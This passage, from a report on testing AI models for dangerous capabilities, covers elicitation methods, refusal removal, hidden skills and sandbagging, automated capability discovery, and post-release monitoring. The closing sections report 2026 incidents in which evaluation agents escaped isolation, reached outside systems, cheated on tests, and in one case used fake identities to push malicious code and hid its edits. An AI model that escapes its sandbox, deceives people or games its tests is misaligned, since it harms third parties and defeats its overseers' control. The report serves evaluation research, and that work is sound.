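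Easy questions can make such progress look small. Suppose a benchmark has 80 questions that every leading model gets right and 20 hard ones. If a new model raises the top score from 90 to 95, the improvement looks slight, but the share of hard questions answered correctly has risen from half to three-quarters. If the hard questions represent the bottleneck in an attack, that increase could be the most important result in the evaluation.

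A fixed set of tests can also be too narrow for a particular model. Meta instead chooses evaluations according to what each model can do. For example, a model that reaches a certain standard in coding is typically then tested for cybersecurity skills. This saves effort on weak models, but it depends on the early tests detecting the relevant skill.

An evaluator can use the threat model to check coverage. For the hospital attack, the evaluator could draw a grid with the four steps down the side and three actors (beginners, the criminal group and an intelligence agency) along the top, and enter each task in the box it tests. The practice network fills one of the 12 boxes. Some of the others may not matter, since an intelligence agency needs little help collecting ransoms. For each empty box that does matter, the evaluator should either write a task or report the box as untested.

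## Bringing out capabilities a model does not show by default

A low score in that grid does not settle whether a model has the skill, because a model can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with ability. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored about 0% on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer them. The expert baseline is about 20%. OpenAI then trained a copy of the model to comply and to be as capable as possible at biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this copy scored above the expert baseline.

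In a default test, the evaluator enters the task once and grades the first answer. A failure shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that tests can't prove that a capability is absent.

Elicitation raises that bound. The methods range from rewording the instructions, which any user can do, to retraining the model, which requires access to its parameters, suitable data and a lot of computing power.

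Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early estimate of how much these methods matter in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed published results on prompting, tools, scaffolds and similar techniques, and converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from ordinary benchmarks and models from 2023 or earlier, so they can't be applied directly to current models. However, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, still gives a range of five to twenty times.

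### Prompts and worked examples

The method that needs the fewest resources changes only the text the model receives. An evaluator can tell the model to plan before acting, break the task into parts, or include a few solved examples to show what a good answer looks like. This takes some hours of work by a person who knows the subject, and almost no computing. Anyone with access to a chat window can do the same, and a beginner can copy a prompt somebody else has posted.

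Grey and Segerie note that seemingly trivial changes in a prompt's format can change scores, so a single prompt is a poor basis for concluding that a model can't do something. But trying many prompts and reporting the best score can overstate what the model can do, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a model's true success rate on 20 tasks is 10%, and an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts. There is about a three-in-four chance that at least one prompt will show a success rate of 20% or more by luck alone.

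The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of tasks and measure the score on another. AISI's protocol has a checklist of similar precautions, such as setting a baseline, running a pilot study and keeping test material from leaking into the preparation. Under the protocol, researchers also record the techniques that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

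Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task in one attempt. The chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 40%. That chance passes 50% at 14 attempts and reaches 95% at 59.

Companies give models different numbers of attempts at a task. According to a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, Anthropic reported results over five attempts for written virology questions, OpenAI over 12 for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind over 10 to 50 for its cybersecurity tests. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 46% in 12 and 92% in 50. A score based on several attempts therefore means little unless the evaluator also gives the number of attempts.

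The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Both assumptions often fail, since a model that lacks a fact it needs for a task will usually lack it on every attempt. A model might average 5% because it always solves the same 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the others. Ten attempts at each task would still give 5%, far below the formula's 40%. If the model instead had a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, ten attempts would give about 33%.

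The target can also react. A person who searches downloaded software for flaws can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, but an intruder in a hospital's network may get only one attempt before the administrators lock the account. Attempts are also not independent if the model keeps notes on what went wrong and uses them in the next attempt, which can help the attacker.

Repeated attempts also help only someone who can recognise a success. An attacker can see whether an exploit opens the system and discard the ones that fail, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols has no easy way to pick the one that works. Wallace and colleagues tested one substitute for this judgement on multiple-choice biology questions. They ran gpt-oss several times and took the most common answer, but the scores did not improve.

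They also fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. (A model with a 5% chance of solving each challenge per attempt would need 28.) They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code, but that so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Evaluators should therefore base the number of attempts they count on the threat model.

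### More computing at run time

A model that starts a fresh attempt loses everything it learnt in the last one. Evaluators can instead let one attempt run for longer, so that the model can notice its mistakes and try something else. They usually limit the number of tokens, steps or hours, and count a model that reaches the limit as having failed.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran on their private hacking tasks. Recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

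The runs were still cheap, averaging about $10 each at the 50-million limit and always costing less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, which a criminal group with a paid account could afford as easily as an evaluator could.

AISI later looked beyond hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with far larger budgets than published tests usually allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, they learnt after each submission whether it was correct, and in the other half they got only an acknowledgement. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, in percentage points (for HealthBench,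 points on its own scale).

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in this study | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
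| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The gains in programming were small partly because the usual token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research for a wider audience, instead starts from 1 million tokens and reports that a tenfold increase raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, the usual limit is very low, and allowing 600 times as many tokens still made almost no difference.

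AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. This suggests that evaluators setting computing budgets should expect large gains on cyberattack tasks and smaller ones on written biology tasks, where answers can be checked only in a laboratory. That is an extrapolation, because none of the five benchmarks measures skill with pathogens.

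The averages in the table are rough. Gains differed widely between models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as correct if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. A real user without the answer key would get results closer to these lower scores, although a small pilot suggested that another model could often pick out the best answer.

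Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small to show everything this year's model can do, and an evaluator who keeps the same budget for comparison will underestimate the progress between them.

The effect is large enough to change a decision. Evaluators often describe a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate. On AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon of the leading models at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had promised extra safeguards at a horizon of eight hours, such a model would reach that threshold only when tested with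 the larger budget.

A low token limit hinders models most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. *The Last Ones* is a practice network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into. No model managed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

To choose a limit, Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here is an invented example with 20 attempts at each limit:

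| Cost per attempt | Successes out of 20 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $40 |
| $10 | 8 | $25 |
| $40 | 10 | $80 |

The cost is lowest at $10 per attempt, and AISI suggests that finding this minimum lets an evaluator estimate capability without overspending. The minimum is a good guide to what a criminal trying to limit spending would do, but it doesn't show the limit of the model's ability, since the $40 attempts succeeded more often. A government that badly wanted one particular break-in would not mind paying $80. To measure what the model could do for that government, the evaluator has to keep raising the budget until the success rate stops rising.

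### Tools and scaffolds

A model that can only write text can't run an exploit it has written. Tools such as a command line, a programming environment or a web browser let it act and see the result. A scaffold organises the work, for instance by keeping a plan, splitting a job between several copies of the model, or having one copy criticise another.

Scaffolds also help make long runs possible, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold replaced the earlier part of the work with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Without something like this, a budget of 50 million tokens would be hard to use. AISI says it could not determine exactly how much of the improvement in its hacking tests came from the scaffold rather than the model.

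Building a good scaffold can take a skilled programmer days or weeks. Copying one takes much less time, and many are public, so an evaluator should assume that any attacker who can install software has the best published scaffold. An evaluator who has built a private scaffold can check it by running it on a public programming benchmark and comparing the result with that of the best public scaffold. If the private scaffold does poorly by comparison, tests that used it have probably also understated the model's hacking skill.

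Testers can often find ways to improve a model's performance by reading the records of its failed attempts. When Wallace and colleagues examined gpt-oss's failures at hacking, most had little to do with security. The model misjudged the time limits on its tools, wasted hours on slow commands, mishandled the format of tool calls, and abandoned promising approaches to guess at the answer. A clearer message about time limits might quickly fix the first problem. Abandoning promising approaches is more likely a real limit of the model, though the next model may not share it.

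They tried a more elaborate scaffold, in which the model proposed several next steps and chose the best, but it improved results only slightly. Their tools were basic, though, and they cite other research in which a scaffold that kept track of the work and handed parts of it to sub-agents did better. Their low scores are therefore weaker evidence of what an attacker with such a scaffold could do.

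### Versions that do not refuse

Since a refusal is weak evidence about what a model can do, evaluators often test a "helpful-only" version, which either never had refusal training or had it reversed. Developers can make one with little extra training. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. The refusal rate on unsafe requests dropped to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests of knowledge.

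Almost anyone can use an open-weight model without its safeguards, because hobbyists publish "uncensored" versions of popular models. If a model is available only through the developer's website, a misuser has to trick it or split a harmful request into parts that look harmless. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as an upper estimate of what such a person could get. That seems reasonable, since most novices in the computer-based biology study had little trouble getting past the safeguards.

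The method's effect depends on the field. It accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology but did not improve its hacking, because the original model had never refused any of the hacking tasks. An evaluator can count the refusals in the first set of results to find out, within an hour, whether the method would help.

### Fine-tuning and hidden skills

Fine-tuning a model on related tasks is the most powerful method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If a model fails at a task and then succeeds after fine-tuning, it may have had the skill all along or learnt it during the fine-tuning.

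In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found a way to test the first possibility. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers therefore knew the models had the skill, and could check whether fine-tuning brought it out without the password.

A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a hidden skill fully. Fine-tuning on one hidden skill also recovered others, even some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning still often worked when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers.

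These results are encouraging for evaluators, but recovery was less reliable without high-quality demonstrations, and people cannot demonstrate skills beyond human ability. The researchers had also hidden the skills by fine-tuning, so it is perhaps unsurprising that more fine-tuning could recover them.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues followed this up in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) with a method of hiding abilities that was harder to reverse. Prompting alone still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. They recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is another reason not to rely on its default behaviour.

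The amount of training needed is a clue to whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it. Ten examples can show a model what an evaluator wants but are too few to teach it virology. If the score rises only after thousands of examples, the model has probably learnt something new, and the risk then depends on whether an attacker could assemble the same examples.

Small-scale fine-tuning is cheap for anyone who has the model's parameters and can rent a few processors. Reinforcement learning on long tasks requires specialist staff, many tasks that a computer can grade, and far more computing power. A state or a large company could do it, but most criminal groups could not.

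### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had a practical reason to test the most expensive methods on gpt-oss, because once it released the model in August 2025, it could not take it back or stop others from retraining it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who had strong technical skills, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then acted as that adversary, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software.

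For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and to answer questions from existing biology datasets. Early experiments showed that it was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. It could use a command line and a browser, but they blocked websites that contained the solutions.

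| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests, partly from no longer refusing | Slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | No better on any test |
| Clearest remaining weakness | Still below experts at correcting protocols | 0% on practice networks without hints |

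On four more biology tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The browser had helped in biology but helped little with hacking, where the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four points.

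OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either field. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The finding contributed to the decision to release the original model.

This is much better evidence than the refusal counts that developers of open models had often offered. If a serious attempt to raise a score leaves it low, weaker adversaries will probably fail too, though strong ones might still succeed. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training dataset was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they did not restore the hazardous documents they had filtered out of the original training. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what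 those models could do with the same fine-tuning.

The hacking result is already out of date. In the August 2025 tests, every model, including o3, scored 0% on the practice networks without hints. In 2026 a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's practice networks from start to finish. AISI's networks differ from those used in the 2025 tests, but the 2025 scores are still not good evidence of what fine-tuning could do with a current model.

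### The EU's requirement

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers who sign it to carry out "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" (Appendix 3.2). Examples include adapting the computing available during the test, the rate limits, the scaffolds and the tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The evaluator must match the elicitation skills of the relevant misusers and the expected context of use. That context covers products the developer plans or is considering, and known uses of similar models that the developer can't rule out for its own model.

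Matching tests to the deployment context catches cases that matching them to the misusers would miss. Suppose the only misuser in a scenario is a novice with a chat window, but the developer plans to sell the model as a programming agent that works unattended overnight. The developer then has to test the model with that agent's tools and running time, because the risk might come from the agent itself.

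Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should get the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They should also have engineers to find software faults and refusals that could artificially lower the results.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared Appendix 3.2 with what eight companies had published about their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported using several of the methods, though OpenAI didn't always specify which methods it used in which test. The institute found no mention of any of the methods in what Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published. These five may have done more than they published, and all eight companies have since released newer models.

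### How much effort is realistic

The Code does not specify how much effort "matching" a misuser takes. AISI breaks the question into three parts: how well the actor can use elicitation techniques, whether the actor knows the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing the actor can afford. Companies seldom quantify these. Stelling and colleagues gave one safety framework a score of 75% for linking its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but wanted more detail on its assumptions about those resources.

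The Code does give figures in its rules on the security of model parameters, where it defines a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. An evaluator could borrow that definition, which resembles the adversary that Wallace and colleagues imagined. But at AISI's average of about $10 per run, €1 million would buy some 100,000 attempts. No evaluator will make that many, so they would have to estimate what such an attacker could achieve from a smaller number.

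One reason to try very hard to bring out a model's capabilities is that a single team tests it for a few weeks, while thousands of people will work on it for as long as it is available. If one of them finds a better technique and publishes it, all the others can use it. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic foundation, accordingly asks in a funding call for evaluations that establish reliable upper bounds on what agents can do within a given budget. The call also lists as an unsolved problem how to measure the human effort that goes into writing prompts and building scaffolds.

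The objection is that almost any model will succeed with enough effort from the evaluator, and the result then measures the evaluator's skill. Hints are the clearest example. If a model breaks into a practice network only after the evaluator has told it where to look, part of the skill was the evaluator's. A scaffold written for one task, or training examples that took specialists months to prepare, has the same effect, but it is harder to notice. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Reporting their scores as "what a novice can do with gpt-oss" would exaggerate the danger, and a developer might then withhold a useful model for no good reason.

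Both sides are right, but about different results. If a model still fails after more effort than any relevant attacker could make, the extra effort is not a problem, and the failure is strong evidence that those attackers would fail too. If the model succeeds, the evaluator has to find out how much of the effort was necessary. It therefore makes sense to begin with the strongest elicitation the evaluator can manage. If the model succeeds, the evaluator can then reduce the effort to find out what weaker actors could do.

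In the hospital attack example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the model reaches the administrator's file in 40% of attempts after extensive reinforcement learning, but in only 5% with a public scaffold and $10 worth of tokens. The 40% matters if the developer is about to publish the parameters, or if a state might steal them. The 5% is closer to what the criminal group of five could get from a paid account. Ten attempts would raise the group's chance of succeeding at least once to about 40%, but it can't count on getting that many, because each failure inside a hospital's network risks discovery. It could, however, spread its attempts over many hospitals.

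If an evaluator reports both figures, along with the hours of work, number of attempts, tokens and training data behind each, readers can use the one that fits the actor they are worried about. Later evaluators can also update the figures. When a better scaffold becomes public or the price of tokens halves, the figure that took fewer resources to produce is the first one to measure again.

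## Looking for capabilities that nobody has listed

Better elicitation can raise a model's score on a task, but somebody has to think of testing that task first. Suppose an evaluator has filled every box in the hospital grid, and the model is also good at persuading volunteer programmers to accept harmful code into software that hospitals use. None of the grid's 12 tests involves volunteer programmers, so the scores would be the same whether or not the model had that skill.

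Evaluators look for capabilities that nobody has listed through open-ended testing, which means exploring a system without a fixed list of tasks. A person or another model tries something and uses the result to choose what to try next.

The results are harder to interpret than a benchmark score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success conclusively shows that a system has a capability, and that a success rate supports statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set. But a tester who is exploring doesn't draw tasks from a defined set. If a model succeeds at 30 of the 100 things the tester happened to try, the 30 successes are real findings, but the 30% doesn't predict how often the model would succeed at other tasks. To measure the worrying capabilities properly, the evaluator has to turn those successes into fixed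 tests.

### What the EU Code requires

Measure 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers who sign the code to include open-ended testing in their evaluations. The testing should improve their understanding of a systemic risk by looking for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Most companies had promised less in their own published frameworks, which scored near zero on commitments to find unknown risks.

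The measure requires no minimum time or particular method for the exploration. The Code's general requirement that evaluations be at least state of the art would make a single afternoon hard to defend, but a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a week is enough.

The measure also requires exploration only for risks the developer has already identified. A developer exploring cyber-offence might discover that the model is unexpectedly good at fraud, but this measure doesn't oblige anyone to explore fraud. The Code relies on its separate search for risks to identify those the developer hasn't yet considered.

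Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an agent did something unexpected in 8% of runs, five random runs would include an example only about a third of the time (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%). The developer must add any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but it can do so only if someone has read the record and noticed its significance.

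### Automated Capability Discovery

Exploration by people is slow. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave the job to a language model instead. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be the same model. The method repeats the following steps:

1. The scientist receives a random selection from an archive of earlier tasks. At first the archive holds only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
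2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks and writes it as a Python program, with several versions of the task, instructions for the subject and a way of scoring the answers. It checks its proposal for errors, looks at how easily the subject solves it and adjusts the difficulty.
3. Software finds the most similar tasks in the archive by comparing numerical representations of the text. The scientist compares its proposal with these neighbours and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
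4. The subject attempts the surviving tasks several times, reasoning step by step.
5. A program scores tasks that have a single correct answer, and GPT-4o judges the others.
6. The results go into the archive. If the subject consistently solves a task, the system records a discovered capability, and if it consistently fails, a failure mode.

Clustering software then groups the tasks by their descriptions, and the system compiles a short report of what it found.

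Lu and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3-8B, in runs of 5,000 rounds each. The run they examined most closely used GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, and produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter. These fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, legal interpretation and creative writing. At about ten cents per task created, 5,000 proposals would cost around $500.

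Some of the findings would have been hard to guess. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue version of a well-known logic riddle, and the researchers couldn't find that version online. But when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement.

In a survey, people found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers agreed fairly well with those of the automated judge, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of answers the judge passed that people also passed, and recall *R* is the share of answers people passed that the judge also passed. For example, if the judge passes 100 answers, people pass 93, and 83 of these are the same, then precision is 83%, recall is 89% and F1 is 0.86. The judge would have wrongly passed 17 answers and wrongly failed 10. The real judge also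 passed slightly too many answers.

Agreement was lowest on the tasks that people rated "very difficult". This is a serious weakness for safety work, because an unexpected dangerous capability would probably appear among the difficult tasks. One of the paper's examples of success also looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three flat views. Taken literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no object fits both, yet the paper presents the answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

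### What an automated search can miss

The search covers only tasks that the scientist model can propose. A model that knows little virology won't propose a good virology task, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may avoid hazardous subjects altogether. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still counted as new, so the search was far from finished.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the process from different random starting points, they got a consistent collection of tasks, which they interpret as a stable signature of the subject model. The consistency could also come from the scientist model, which will tend to propose similar tasks and miss the same ones each time. An evaluator should therefore use several different scientist models before concluding that an area contains no unexpected capabilities.

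A recorded failure is also weak evidence, because the subject's only help was an instruction to reason step by step, which the paper calls a lightweight form of elicitation. Some of the "failure modes" might disappear with better elicitation.

None of the discoveries the paper highlights is dangerous. To search for dangerous ones, an evaluator would need to start the archive with tasks from a hazardous field, use a scientist that rarely refuses, give the subject tools, and have experts check the difficult answers. Each of these changes costs money, and the evaluator would also need to keep the search secure because it would invent hazardous tasks.

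AISI has since automated a different part of the work, reading what agents did. It released Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts, and in October 2026 it released another, Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to investigate closely. These tools can reveal surprises in tests designed for something else. In July 2026, the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have mistaken some of that cheating for skill.

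### Exploration by experts

A person who knows a field can recognise when a strange or half-correct answer is worth pursuing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes an example. A team from CAISI, the US government centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Early access helped the team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version.

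The team found two previously unknown security weaknesses and at first thought both were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. After further analysis, the team found that an attacker could combine them with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time.

A fixed test would probably have recorded two failed attacks and ended there. The CAISI team returned to an apparent dead end because its members knew enough to doubt that it was one. They were looking for weaknesses in a product rather than dangerous skills in a model, but a virologist who examines a model's laboratory advice needs the same kind of judgement.

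Experts mostly find what their training has prepared them to see, so a team of security specialists could easily overlook an alarming answer about chemistry. Outside experts also tend to get limited access and little time. Suppose an unlisted capability takes an average of 100 hours of exploration to find, and discoveries come at random. One expert working four eight-hour days would have about a 27% chance of finding it (1 − e^(−0.32)), and a team of five, each working those hours, would have about an 80% chance. If one expert finds nothing, the capability may well still be there.

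Recording how the number of new findings changes over time helps a team judge when to stop. If the team was still making discoveries at the end, it stopped too early. A week without new findings is a better reason to stop, though the team may only have run out of ideas.

### Writing scenarios and estimating their likelihood

Evaluators can also look for unlisted hazards without running a model. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining detailed disaster scenarios with insurance underwriting, which estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be.

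Their approach comes from terrorism insurance. Under a US government programme, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise specified a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the hour and wind direction. With that much detail, an insurer can work out which of its customers' buildings would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already occurred. Writing a scenario moves a catastrophe from the first group to the second. Underwriters then estimate a probability and a loss for each scenario, decision-makers combine the estimates, and the writers start again, using what they have learnt.

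In the simplest version of their mathematics, the total loss over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of harmful events in the period and each Z is the loss from one event. The average total is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss per event.

Imagined events can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose AI-assisted break-ins happen 20 times a year and cost $5 million each, for an average of $100 million a year. Scenario writers then describe an attack that would cost $50 billion, and underwriters give it a 1% chance of happening in any year. This adds $500 million a year to the average, so an analyst who looked only at past events would have counted one-sixth of the estimated risk. But if the true chance is 0.1%, the scenario adds only $50 million. Underwriters have no past cases to learn from, so an error of that size is quite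 possible.

The paper argues for keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. This seems sensible, because people who have just written a gripping story are poor judges of how likely it is. Spelling out every step can also reduce alarm. A vague fear that "AI might destroy the power grid" is hard to assess, but an underwriter given a scenario with ten steps can point to the three that probably wouldn't work.

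Scenarios can draw attention to harms that involve many people and organisations, which an automated search or an expert with a chat window is unlikely to find. They can't show that a model has the capability a story requires, so someone still has to turn the story into a task and test the model on it. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't eliminate deep uncertainty, because people will fail to imagine some events however many stories they write. Their paper sets out a proposal and a mathematical model, and the proposal's benefits depend on how well real teams would carry it out.

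### Monitoring after release

Some behaviour appears only when a model works for a long time outside a test environment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an example from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before allowing wider use inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The long runs on connected systems that worried Anthropic were hard to test in a short time.

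The institute concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It wants developers to rely more on releasing models in stages and watching them in use. The example supports this, because Anthropic found the behaviour while it still controlled who could use the model.

Measure 3.5 of the EU Code requires developers to monitor models once they are on the market. The European Commission suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, analysing logs while protecting privacy, and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow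 the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections matter especially for unlisted capabilities, because a developer may not want to hear about a danger its own tests missed.

Organisations other than the developer can also monitor how AI is used. AISI analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to understand which tasks agents perform. Such a study can reveal a use that no evaluator had considered, but the existence of a tool doesn't show that agents can use it well.

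As with influence campaigns, monitoring comes late and can't cover copies of a model that people run on their own computers. It also has to pick out rare events from ordinary use. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which ten reveal something dangerous. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

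### Agents that went beyond their tasks in 2026

In 2026, evaluators accidentally discovered some behaviour that nobody had listed. In three sets of incidents, agents acted against real organisations or people during cyber evaluations.

| Evaluator | How the agents reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They used a software flaw to get out of an isolated environment | They broke into Hugging Face |
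| Anthropic and an outside partner | A configuration error connected them by mistake | They reached outside systems in four incidents |
| AISI | The evaluators allowed it | They took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards in its July test because it expected the models to stay in their isolated environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Software isolation is especially weak protection in a hacking test, because a model that does well on the test may also be able to escape the isolation.

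An environment that its owner describes as offline may still have a connection to the internet. After the break-in, OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses in its training environments, and they found flaws in almost every remaining service. In September, an agent in a supposedly offline training run reached an outside chatbot.

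In Anthropic's case, the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had some reason to think its targets weren't real. The company then searched its old records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring about this type of incident, but a search that starts from signs of internet access would miss unexpected behaviour that happened entirely offline.

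### What happened in AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of such an event. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them. Each agent had to complete a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. On July 28, the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

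In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although it says that in several cases the attempt nearly succeeded.

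One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

The agents used deception that nobody had asked for and kept it up over many steps, which was more than AISI had anticipated. Runs that were supposed to be separate also affected one another. A score that recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge would have shown none of this.

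Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which came from nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, an average of about nine runs each. But a model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of getting through nine without incident. The 21% isn't a dependable rate either, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and runs in which agents reuse what an earlier agent left behind are not independent trials.

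### How much the test itself was to blame

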